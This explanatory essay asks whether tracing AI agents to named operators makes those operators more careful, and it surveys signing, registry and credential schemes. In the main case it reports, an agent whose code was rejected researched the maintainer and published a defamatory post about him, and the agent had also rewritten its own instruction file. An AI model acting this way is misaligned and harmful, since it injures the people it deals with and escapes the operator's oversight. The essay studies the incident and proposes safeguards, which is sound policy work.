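# Whether tracing AI agents' actions to a named person makes their operators more careful

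## The problem of agents with unknown operators

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, browsing, buying or changing code, with little step-by-step instruction. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and controls its instructions, tools and accounts. Free software now lets anyone with a home computer run an agent for days, and the people who receive its messages often cannot find out who the operator is. Proposals to address this include cryptographic signatures on an agent's requests, checks by websites on the bots that visit them, and compulsory registration. All of these proposals rest partly on the assumption that operators who can be named will watch their agents more closely, and that the agents will then do less damage.

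In February 2026, an AI agent did harm on GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code and discuss changes to it. At the time, nobody could say whose agent it was. The episode is unusually well documented.

### What MJ Rathbun did

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he writes that a surge of poor contributions from coding agents had already left the project short of reviewing time. The maintainers had made it a rule that a human who understands the change must take responsibility for any new code.

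In the second week of February, an account named crabby-rathbun opened a pull request (a proposal to change a project's code, which a maintainer accepts or closes). The account belonged to an agent that ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own machine, and its website introduced it as MJ Rathbun, a specialist in scientific code. The request would have replaced one array function with a faster equivalent in three files. The agent measured a 36% reduction in the operation's running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted that the task was labelled "Good first issue", which projects put on easy jobs that newcomers can learn from. Shambaugh closed the request, saying the issue was for human contributors.

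The agent then searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub. It found an accepted change of his with a 25% speed-up, compared that with its own 36%, and published a post of about 1,100 words on its website accusing him by name of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a fiefdom. According to Shambaugh, the post also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the web. The agent linked to the post under the closed request. In a second post, *Two Hours of War*, the agent (Rathbun, 2026) put these actions under the heading "Counterattack" and listed "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons.

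An apology soon followed. The copy on the reference site Longterm Wiki opens by admitting that the agent had crossed a line. The attack stayed online, and the agent kept working. On 12 February, Rathbun (2026) reported in *Morning Later* looking after open requests at seven other projects, and complained that people kept adding warnings to the requests that a language model was behind the account.

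Shambaugh argued that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice nobody can find out whose computer it runs on. Setting up OpenClaw requires no identification. Moltbook, a social network for agents that had opened a couple of weeks earlier, required only an unverified X account. So he publicly asked the person responsible to get in touch, anonymously if they liked.

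### What the operator admitted

Somebody came forward as the operator about six days after the attack and accepted the offer of anonymity. Shambaugh's follow-up, *The Operator Came Forward*, reprints parts of the statement. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could find bugs in scientific software, fix them and get the fixes accepted. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of reach. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. Whatever the motive, both arrangements made the operator harder to trace.

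The operator gave the agent little day-to-day guidance, describing it as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". They had told the agent to set its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, from checking mentions to opening and answering requests, and to keep a blog so that they could read about the work without receiving messages. Typical instructions were "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported that a maintainer had commented, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". A cautious designer would want the agent to refer such matters to a human, but the operator told it to stop.

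The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it before the agent posted it. When the agent passed on the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professional and, by their own account, did nothing else. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

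The operator also published the agent's instruction file. OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a text document called SOUL.md. This one described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. Its rules forbade the agent to be an asshole or leak private material, and allowed everything else. Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was. It contained no instruction to harm anybody and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model past its safety training. The instructions did invite the agent to rewrite the file as it learned, provided it told the user, and the operator could not say when the lines about free speech and not standing down had been added or changed. However those lines were introduced, an operator who does not know an agent's current instructions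 is not usefully supervising it.

The statement did not explain why the operator let the agent run for six days after the attack. Shambaugh guesses that the operator saw the story spread and was too curious about the experiment to end it. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and the account then became inactive.

### How far the agent acted alone

All of this relies on the account of an anonymous person with a reason to play down their part. Shambaugh therefore made his own estimates. He puts a 75% chance on the agent having written and published the attack without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it, 20% on the operator having ordered it or foreseen and approved it, and 5% on a human having posed as an agent. In the first case, he thinks the truth lies somewhere between the operator writing a combative file and neglecting the likely result, and the agent gradually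 changing the file through its own edits.

Much of Shambaugh's evidence comes from the account's activity log. His earlier follow-up, *Forensics and More Fallout*, reconstructs a continuous 59-hour block of work from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the attack appearing eight hours in. He adds that the research and the long posts came too fast for a person working by hand, and that the operator's statement differs from the agent's posts in spelling, voice and type of apostrophe. However, there are no logs beyond GitHub, and the operator could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours.

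The log is good evidence that no human was posing as the agent. It is much weaker evidence on the harder question of whether somebody typed one sentence of instruction in the eighth hour. Willison thought the behaviour looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but noted that it would be trivial to prompt one to do it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* stated that public information could not settle whether an autonomous agent was involved. The 75% estimate is best read as the considered judgement of a well-informed victim.

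An agent's degree of autonomy matters a good deal to whether naming its operator would deter harassment, though Shambaugh thinks the exact degree matters little because easy, untraceable harassment is bad either way. An operator who orders an attack is a harasser with a new tool, and being named would deter that person, if at all, in the way it deters other harassers. If the operator merely failed to supervise the agent, naming can work only by making them supervise it. The argument for traceability has to hold for this second kind of operator, which Shambaugh's odds suggest is the more likely kind in this case.

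### Who bears the cost

A vendor is a company that hosts the AI model an agent calls and keeps account records of those calls. Rathbun's operator used several vendors, so each had only part of the record. Vendors and the services that resell access to them can also set conditions. On 15 February, *The Complexity of Community* (Rathbun, 2026) listed an open request, made by a bot, to delete the "attack pages" from the agent's website to comply with the model terms of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. A third party is someone who is affected by an agent but neither runs it nor agreed to deal with it. Shambaugh was one, as were the maintainers of the other projects to which the agent sent code.

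Cost-shifting means gaining from an agent's work while others bear part of the burden, such as server load, review time or damage to reputation. The attack was a dramatic example, but the ordinary pull requests also fit the definition. The operator got an interesting experiment, and the agent, Rathbun, mentioned hopes in *About MJ Rathbun* of earning cryptocurrency to pay for more computing, while volunteers had more code to read. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) explains why this has become a general problem. The effort of preparing a contribution used to act as a rough filter on what maintainers received, but that effort has fallen sharply while the effort of reviewing has not.

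Maintainers can close an unwanted request and block the account in a few seconds, so a defender of the experiment could fairly say that a single request is a small burden. But someone first has to identify it as an unwanted agent request, every project the agent visits has to do the same, and the operator can easily open a new account. Shambaugh did close the request. The harm came afterwards, on a website where he could not block anything, and he spent hours that same day writing a public answer. The Decoder reports that roughly a quarter of those who commented on the affair took the agent's side.

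### What a name would add

People often confuse four terms that have different meanings. Suppose an agent sends so many requests to a small theatre's website that the booking page fails for an afternoon.

- **Authentication** is checking that a message comes from the holder of a particular key or account. The theatre verifies a digital signature and learns that one key signed all the requests.
- **Attribution** is linking the agent's action to the operator responsible for it. A record shows that the key belongs to a Ms Hall, who runs a ticket-comparison business.
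- **Accountability** is having to answer for the action to someone who can impose a consequence. Ms Hall's hosting company demands an explanation and can close her account.
- **Liability** is a legal duty to make good the loss. A court orders Ms Hall to pay for the missed bookings.

Any of these can be present without the next. Rathbun's posts were authenticated in a sense from the start, since they all came from the same accounts. When Shambaugh appealed for the operator to come forward, he asked claimants to send him a unique key and then post it from one of those accounts. This would prove that they controlled the agent without revealing their name. The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, which likewise showed that the writer could publish there but didn't identify them.

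A junior programmer working under their own name may be just as annoyed when a maintainer rejects their code, but a vindictive post would follow them to the next project and the next job interview. Their employer can reprimand or dismiss them, and they want to keep their colleagues' good opinion. An agent has no wages or career to lose, and Shambaugh stresses that it can be edited or endlessly copied. The agent itself made a similar argument in a GitHub comment that he quotes and considers confused. It wrote that a boss can warn or sack a subordinate, whereas an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. An operator can also shut an agent down, but the comment is right that an agent doesn't fear punishment as an employee does. Fear of consequences can therefore restrain an agent only if a human feels that fear.

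Press coverage of the affair offers a comparison in which the person responsible was named. The technology site Ars Technica published an article about Rathbun containing quotations that Shambaugh had never said, because a reporter had relied on AI tools. The site retracted the article and apologised. The reporter publicly took responsibility and lost his job, according to the OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026). Shambaugh thinks this shows the system of reputation working properly, since readers knew whom to blame and the publication had to respond. He is right about the correction, but the reporter's name was on the article before it was published, and that did not prevent the false quotations from appearing.

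### Four links from a name to less harm

Shambaugh concluded that agents need identification, that their ownership should be traceable, and that operators should be liable for what they do. The claim that such measures would make operators more careful has four parts, and each depends on the one before:

1. Somebody traces the agent's action to a person.
2. That person can expect the action to cost them something.
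3. The expected cost leads them to supervise the agent.
4. The supervision prevents harm.

An operator's exposure is the loss they can expect to bear for harm the agent does, allowing for the chance of escaping it, so a heavy penalty that is almost never imposed may create very little exposure. Supervision is whatever an operator does to prevent or stop harm, such as setting limits, reviewing actions, monitoring the agent or shutting it down. Because every step has to hold, moderate weakness in each adds up. If each step held four times in five, independently of the others, they would all hold about two times in five.

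In the Rathbun case, the chain failed at the first step because nobody traced the agent, but tracing it might not have changed the operator's behaviour. Shambaugh later found some clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he feared setting off a witch hunt. If the operator had been named, the consequences could have ranged from brief embarrassment to mass harassment, and it is hard to say which a person would have expected when first switching the agent on.

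Supervision might have helped both before and after the attack. Beforehand, the operator could have required approval for any post about a named person, or answered when the agent asked what to do. Whether they should have seen the need is debatable, because the instruction file was tame and operators' foresight is limited. After the attack, the operator knew about the reaction, so limited foresight was no longer an excuse. They could have taken the post down and stopped the agent within minutes, but they left it running. If exposure makes any difference to operators, one would most expect to see it in those six days, when the operator lacked only a reason to act.

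Attribution can be useful even if it deters nobody. An injured person who wants compensation needs the name of someone with money, but asking for an agent to be shut down only requires a way to reach its operator. Shambaugh could ask for a shutdown once he could reach the operator, even though he never learned who it was. A working contact address on the first day might have spared him most of the week's trouble. A registration scheme could therefore be worthwhile as a way to reach operators, even if it didn't make them more careful.

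## What a signed request proves

Tracing an agent's action to a person first requires knowing which agent sent the message, which a digital signature can establish. The signer's software generates two linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it publishes. It combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. If somebody alters the message, the check fails, and nobody without the private key can make a signature that passes. However, the check identifies only the key, not who holds it.

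Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard that applies such signatures to automated visits to websites. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a working-group draft on 1 September 2026. The current version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), is by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google.

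### Why browser labels and network addresses fell short

A program that visits a website sends a label, the user-agent string, which names the browser or bot, but any program can copy another's label. Even honest agents have a reason to send a misleading label, because many of them drive an ordinary Chrome browser and a site may not display properly unless they identify as Chrome. Cloudflare noted in its original proposal that agents had no clear way to identify themselves as semi-automated browsers.

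A network (IP) address is harder to fake, but it identifies a machine rather than its user. Cloud companies own large blocks of addresses and rent out the machines behind them, so several firms may share one address, and a site that blocks it can shut out innocent firms. The company behind an agent could buy its own block, but Meunier and Major object that this is expensive, takes specialist knowledge and may bring addresses with a bad reputation from earlier use. They also rule out a secret password for each site, because it would suit a few partnerships but not an agent that might visit any site.

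### One request and its three headers

Take Ms Hall's ticket-comparison agent from the earlier example, and suppose that it signs its requests to the theatre. It adds three headers, which are lines of text that travel with a request and that a person browsing never sees:

- **Signature-Agent** gives the web address where the agent's public keys are, in this case a file on the domain of Ms Hall's business.
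- **Signature-Input** lists what the signature covers, when the agent made it, when it expires and which key to use. It also carries a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.
- **Signature** holds the signature itself, a string of characters that the agent computes from everything on that list.

The theatre's server reads the address, fetches the keys from it and uses the right one to check the signature. It keeps a copy of the keys so that it doesn't have to fetch them again on later visits. The theatre would usually leave this work to a company such as Cloudflare that handles its incoming traffic.

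Meunier and Major insist that the server look up the address and the key as a pair. If it searched by key alone, a rival could sign with his own key, which the server already knew from his own site, and put Ms Hall's address in the first header. The server would find the signature valid and blame Ms Hall. She could do nothing about it, because the server would never have checked her list of keys.

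The signature must cover the domain that the agent is visiting and the Signature-Agent line, but it need not cover the page, the type of request or the content that the agent sends. Anyone who obtains a signature with only this minimum coverage can reuse it for any page on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether a signature has been used before.

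Unless an agent adds a digest of what it is sending, its signature on a blog post or comment shows that the key was used to sign a request to that site, but not that the signature covered those words. Leaving out the content is sensible for the standard's main purpose, since most automated traffic only reads pages. But in a dispute over harm like the attack on Shambaugh, anyone using the signature as evidence would need it to cover the digest.

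### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature proves only that somebody who holds a key published at a certain address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent", and add that it doesn't show whether the agent is benign or has permission for what it is doing. An agent can also drop its address and set up another. The protocol is meant for honest senders who want sites to recognise them.

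They also leave three related problems out of scope: authenticating human users, authorisation (deciding what an agent may do) and delegation (showing that a person gave the agent authority to act for them). The protocol also gives sites no way to share their assessments of an agent, so one theatre can't use it to learn that an agent misbehaved at another.

In the terms introduced earlier, Web Bot Auth supplies authentication but not attribution. Meunier and Major warn that tying a key to a particular human exposes personal information and makes tracking easier, and they prefer keys that stand for a company, a role or a bot. A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), describes a card on which an agent can list a name, a contact address and a purpose, but the card is optional and whoever runs the agent fills it in. Registers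 and delegation credentials could supply more identifying information.

The standard has no way to revoke a stolen key. If a thief copied Ms Hall's key, she could only remove it from her published list, and any server with a stored copy of the list would keep accepting the key until its next refresh. In the meantime, a signature would not even prove that a request came from her.

The signer is often a platform rather than the agent's operator. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines "signed agents" as agents that end users generally direct, with requests signed by the platform that hosts the agent or its browser. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs all its browser traffic with one key, though Amazon plans keys for individual customers. When a site receives abuse from such a service, the signature identifies a large company that the site could probably have guessed,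 but not which of the company's customers gave the instructions.

Cloudflare regards this as a serious gap. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a November 2026 position paper in which Cloudflare's Bryan Becker complains that a site sees the agent but not the person behind it, and bears the consequences when something goes wrong. Cloudflare now offers a partial remedy, a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. The site still needs the platform's records to find out who the account belongs to.

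A signature also doesn't show whether an AI model had any part in the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity, much as a bot can log in with a person's password, and proposes a separate test for whether a model is taking part.

Shambaugh would have learned almost nothing about MJ Rathbun from Web Bot Auth. The agent ran on the operator's own virtual machine with free software, so no platform would have signed its requests. Its operator could have generated a key in a few minutes and published it on the agent's website. A valid signature would have led back to that website, which Shambaugh had already read. The agent's requests went to GitHub's servers, so he would not have seen the signature, and GitHub already knew which account was sending them.

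### What a site still gains

This is nevertheless useful to websites. A site can recognise the same sender on later visits, even after the sender has moved to a different host or changed its keys. It can also reject impostors. A scraper that labels itself as OpenAI's agent fails the check because it doesn't have OpenAI's key, which protects OpenAI from blame for the scraper's behaviour. A site can also slow down or block one sender without harming others who rent machines from the same cloud company. Meunier and Major say the address alone is enough for uses such as limiting traffic, setting access rules and auditing a bot's behaviour.

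Signing could make operators modestly more careful, even without names, because an agent that loses an address a site has trusted for months has to start again as a stranger. How much that matters depends on how sites treat strangers. An operator loses almost nothing by abandoning an address if new or unsigned visitors get the same access as trusted ones, but a good record is valuable if a site lets newcomers load only a few pages an hour. The standard doesn't encourage sites to restrict newcomers. Meunier and Major say that a missing signature gives a site no information about the sender, and they leave the response to the site.

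The pressure would fall mostly on platforms. If a large shop blocked a platform's signed shopping agent, all of the platform's customers would lose access, so the platform has a reason to find and remove the few who cause trouble. An individual running one agent at home has much less to lose and can replace the address in an afternoon.

Some agents will stay outside the system. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) predicts that large, reputable companies will sign, because they would lose customers if they were blocked, and that the makers of ticket-scalping tools and similar software will not. Prosopo sells bot detection, so it has an interest in the problem remaining unsolved, but its prediction is credible because signing is voluntary and crawlers that hide their identity already exist. Agents with no bad intent can also go unnoticed. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers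 of public services, warns that some agents work inside the user's own logged-in browser, where they may look to the service like an ordinary customer.

Sites therefore still have to judge behaviour. Akamai, which like Cloudflare is a large company that delivers and protects web traffic, says in *The new reality of automated traffic* that the protocol verifies where a request comes from but doesn't define trust. Cloudflare itself wrote in 2026 that some bots are wanted and some humans are unwanted, and that a site needs to know what a visitor intends and does.

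### Who signs and who checks

Several of the largest companies had started signing requests by late 2026, though most signed only part of their traffic. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* states that Google signs only a subset of the requests from its Google-Agent, and advises sites to keep checking network addresses and browser labels as well. Meta has made no announcement, but from around 12 October, Jérôme Segura of the bot-detection company DataDome noticed signatures on some requests from Meta's personal agent, Muse, and from one of Meta's crawlers. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Segura still saw relatively few signed requests at the end of the month and gave no count.

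Cloudflare validates signatures across its network and requires senders to register their keys before it treats their traffic as verified. DataDome checks Meta's signatures for its customers, and Google says the major bot-detection services support the protocol. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have also added support. In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to build agent payment schemes on the same protocol. Sites can therefore easily buy the means to check signatures, but few requests are signed.

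### Compulsory signing on the telephone network

Signing is voluntary on the web, so nobody can yet observe the effects of requiring it universally there. The nearest precedent is telephone calls. Fraudulent callers often display a false number, and most telephone companies in the United States must now sign calls under a scheme called STIR/SHAKEN. The requirement took effect for large companies in 2021, and Canada's regulator ordered its providers to adopt the scheme from the end of November that year.

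*Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the US Federal Communications Commission, describes how phone companies sign calls. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed token containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade of A, B or C. The company that delivers the call fetches the first company's public key to check the token, and can use the result when deciding whether to block or label the call.

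The grade, or attestation level, shows how much the signing company claims to know about its direct customer. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, collects monthly figures from hundreds of telephone companies that use its products. The table lists the three levels with figures from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

| Level | What the signing company asserts | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level |
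|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and the customer may use this number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but not whether they may use this number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The scheme relies on companies to vouch for their customers. The signature proves which company signed, but *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) observes that the claim about the caller rests entirely on that company's word. A company earns money from the calls it carries, so it has some reason to rate callers generously. TransNexus found that the ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls (automated calls, mostly unwanted in this context) had given an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

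A call with a C is about five times as likely to be a robocall as a call with an A. But many unwanted calls still arrive with a valid signature. Multiplying the shares in the table puts signed robocalls at about 1.4% of all calls, while TransNexus puts robocalls of every kind at 3.2%. So roughly two in five robocalls are signed, and nearly two in five of those have an A. This estimate is rough because TransNexus reports that 54.8% of calls arrive signed, but its three levels add up to only 47.5%, and it doesn't explain the difference.

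A robocall can get an A without anyone lying. A sales company can rent a number properly, give its real name and then ring thousands of people who don't want to hear from it, and its telephone company would be right to give those calls an A. In much the same way, a correctly signed agent can swamp a theatre's booking page.

Signing also remains far from universal after five years. The signatures work only on internet-based telephone networks, and *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) explains that a call loses its attestation when it crosses an older link. TNS (2025), a company that sells call-screening services, found that 84% of traffic between the biggest US carriers was signed in the first half of 2025, but that fraudsters were exploiting smaller carriers with older equipment. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025), TransNexus wrote that it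 suspects some companies deliberately send calls over old links to remove their own names from the calls. Coverage is improving, though, and calls with an A rose from 25.2% of the total in October 2025 to 33.8% ten months later.

### What happened to unwanted calls

Compulsory signing has not reduced unwanted calls as much as many people hoped. *Robocalls* (2026), a study of unwanted calls in several countries, cites earlier research into why the scheme failed to reduce them. Americans received more than 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts in 2025, according to Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls*. That total is a poor measure of the scheme because the signatures don't cover texts. But Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*, from November 2026, still puts illegal robocalls alone in the billions each month.

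*Spoofing Against Spoofing* reported in 2023 that about a quarter of calls with a B, and a third of those with a C, were robocalls. By August 2026, the reported shares had fallen to 3.8% and 7.8%. The drop is weak evidence of an improvement overall, because the two sets of figures may define robocalls differently and robocallers may have moved to unsigned routes or to the A level.

Whether signing works also depends on what one expects it to do. STIR/SHAKEN was a measure against false numbers, and a scheme could succeed at that without reducing the number of unwanted calls. The law firm Mintz (2025) reports that the FCC asked for comments on whether to judge the scheme by its effect on illegally spoofed calls or on all illegal robocalls. One cannot tell from either total how many calls there would have been without signing.

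For AI agents, the telephone figures are most useful as evidence about deliberate abuse. Approved companies are legally required to sign these calls, yet determined callers still get through by finding a careless company, an old link or a grade they don't deserve. A voluntary scheme in which senders publish their own keys is unlikely to do better against them. However, the web has no equivalent of the old telephone links, and a website can refuse a visitor more freely than a telephone company can refuse a call. The figures are much less useful for judging operators like Rathbun's, who may have been negligent rather than malicious. That would require knowing whether legitimate businesses called more considerately once their calls were signed, and call totals don't separate those businesses from criminals.

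Regulators have responded by putting more pressure on the companies that sign. Signatures help investigators trace an illegal call back to the company that let it in. In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter conditions for each grade and tougher requirements for companies to check whose traffic they accept. *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a coalition of state attorneys general that supports such checks. By September the FCC had also expelled 14 providers from US networks for breaking its robocall rules, according to *The FCC wants consumers to rate their telecom's anti-robocall protections* (Johnson, 2026).

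A telephone company also needs a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities before it can sign, and must renew it periodically. Under Web Bot Auth, anyone with a web address can publish keys, and no authority can bar a signer from the web. Cloudflare comes closest because it decides which senders count as verified on all the sites it serves, but a sender it turns away can keep signing, or stop signing and visit sites without identifying itself.

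## How an agent is linked to a person

A signature on an agent's request identifies a key, but somebody still has to link that key to a person or a company. Operators can do this before the agent starts work by registering it or signing a statement about it, though this depends on their taking part. Otherwise, an investigator can look for the operator after the agent has done harm, which depends on help from the vendors whose models the agent calls.

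No common standard exists for either. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

### Delegation credentials

A delegation credential is a signed statement that a particular person has authorised a particular agent to do certain things for a limited time. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that anyone dealing with the instance could look up information about it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the user's authority and extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account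 from another. In this scheme, one token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe a version that doesn't rely on a central login provider. An issuer vouches for a fact about somebody, a holder keeps the resulting credential, and a verifier checks it. For Ms Hall's ticket-comparison agent, the process might run like this:

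1. A bank or government identity service that already knows Ms Hall signs a credential confirming who she is.
2. Her agent generates its own pair of keys.
3. Ms Hall signs a delegation that names the agent's public key and sets limits. The agent may compare prices and reserve two seats, may spend up to £80, and must stop at the end of the month.
4. The agent presents both documents to the theatre. The theatre checks the signatures, makes the agent prove that it holds the right key, and compares the request with the limits.
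5. The theatre also consults a revocation registry, a list of credentials that are no longer good. If Ms Hall changes her mind or a thief copies the key, she or the issuer adds the credential to that list.

With delegation, which Web Bot Auth leaves out, the theatre learns that a named person is behind the agent and what she has allowed it to do. If the agent tries to spend £200 and that is over her limit, the theatre can refuse. This protection would work even if being named had no effect on Ms Hall, because she only has to set the limit once and the theatre then enforces it.

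However, the limits bind an agent only where somebody checks them. MJ Rathbun published its attack on its own website, where no verifier would have asked for a credential, without spending anyone's money. Limits on spending and access work much better in shops and banks than in places where an agent can do harm just by writing.

The link to a person is also only as reliable as the issuer's check in the first step. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register unlimited valid identifiers at almost no cost, because anyone can create one from a public key in their system. They prefer this to a central registrar because, they argue, people copy and retire agents too quickly, on too many unconnected platforms, for one registrar to keep up. They may be right about the speed, but a self-created identifier doesn't identify a person until an issuer vouches for its owner. If the issuer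 is careless, the link is unreliable, just as a caller rating is when a telephone company gives every caller an A.

They also worry that someone could earn trust with one model and then quietly replace it with a worse one, so they add "fingerprints" of the model and of its usual behaviour. These help people decide whether to rely on an agent, but they matter much less for finding the person responsible. Rathbun's operator, for example, switched models repeatedly but was the person responsible throughout.

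### Registries that keep the name back

Ms Hall may not want every theatre to know who she is. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an arrangement that 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and industry worked out at a workshop in August 2026. The operator registers the agent with an independent registry and receives a pseudonymous identifier. Sites see only the identifier, but the registry can match it to a legal person when there is cause, much as a car's number plate can be traced to its owner.

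The registry can also hold a profile of the agent. Hadfield and colleagues want this profile to include the models and suppliers behind the agent, the person or company it acts for (its principal), what it is authorized to do, and who authorized it. Each site decides how much of this to ask for. It might ignore identity when an agent reads a page, check that an identifier exists when the agent reserves a seat, and require the principal's name before a large payment. A neutral third party could keep the sensitive records in escrow and release them only through due process of law, after the agent had caused harm.

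The workshop's identifiers are "pairwise", which in identity systems normally means a different identifier for each site. Two theatres then can't combine their records to track Ms Hall across the web, but they also can't warn each other about her agent. If the scheme is to catch an operator who causes a little trouble in many places, the registry itself will have to collect the complaints and work out which ones concern the same agent.

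Hadfield and colleagues say the arrangement needs no new law and could start with companies adopting existing standards. That makes it easier to begin but weakens the comparison with number plates. Police can stop a car that has no plate, but a theatre that turned away every unregistered agent would lose sales, and an operator who expected complaints would have little reason to register. The due process requirement protects Ms Hall from idle curiosity, but a theatre that has lost one afternoon's bookings may find that getting her name costs more than the bookings were worth.

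### Estonia's agent code

Estonia is trying to build a state system of digital identities for AI agents. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) reports that on 17 June Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's proposal for "AI ID codes". The codes would let agents act for people, companies or organisations within set limits, in a way that others could verify and audit. An owner could, for example, allow an agent to view data but not change it, or to prepare payments below a certain sum. Michal said it had to be clear who was acting for whom, with what rights, and who was ultimately responsible.

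Luukas Ilves, writing in a personal capacity, explains in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that Estonia aimed to extend its existing systems for electronic identity and delegated authority to agents, without granting them legal personhood. He disagreed with some newspapers' reports that Estonia was about to give bots legal rights.

Liina Vahtras, Estonia's economy and industry minister, is in charge of the plan. She used to run the country's e-Residency programme. People already let agents read their email, check their bank balances and buy flights, and some hand over their card details. Vahtras argues that these habits create security risks and call for state regulation, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Under her draft, a shared register would link an agent's code to a person, so that the authorities could check whom the agent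 was acting for. This addresses a real problem, because when an agent uses its owner's login, a bank can't easily tell from its records which of them made a payment.

The government allowed 12 days for comments on the draft law on AI agents. Practitioners, state bodies and lawyers criticised it, while other ministries did not comment, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), a report in the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости. By the deadline, the State Chancellery was the only government body that had approved it.

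The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, the company called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. Arne Ansper, its development manager, argued that registering an agent doesn't make it secure, and that the agent would also need a means of authentication and signing as strong as the national ID card. He warned that overall security could fall if people gave broad powers to an agent with weaker protection.

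Ansper's objection is central to whether the code can identify anyone. The register would show that the code belonged to Ms Hall, but unless the agent had to prove its right to use the code, anyone who had seen it could copy it and she would get the blame. Web Bot Auth has the opposite fault, because it authenticates an agent without linking it to a person.

The government narrowed the plan so that at first only individuals will be able to register, with one agent each. It will see how that works before going further. A small trial limits the damage from mistakes, but it also leaves out companies, whose agents are among the most likely to send heavy traffic to other people's websites. Vahtras now describes the purpose more modestly too. She says the codes will help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but will not give agents identities of their own.

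*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 12 November Estonia's cabinet approved a bill to amend the Public Information Act so that people can register a code for AI agents. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the aims are to show whether a person or their agent performed an action, and to ensure that the agent's actions are safe, controllable and linked to a specific human. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. The bill needs a vote in parliament to become law.

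Teige thinks the harder question is who authorised a given action. A code can show that an agent belongs to Ms Hall without showing that she told it to buy forty tickets. For third parties, the larger limitation is that registration under the bill is optional. The code should be useful to careful owners who want their bank to know which actions were the agent's. An operator like Rathbun's, who kept personal data away from the agent, would presumably not apply for one.

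### Tracing an agent through a vendor's logs

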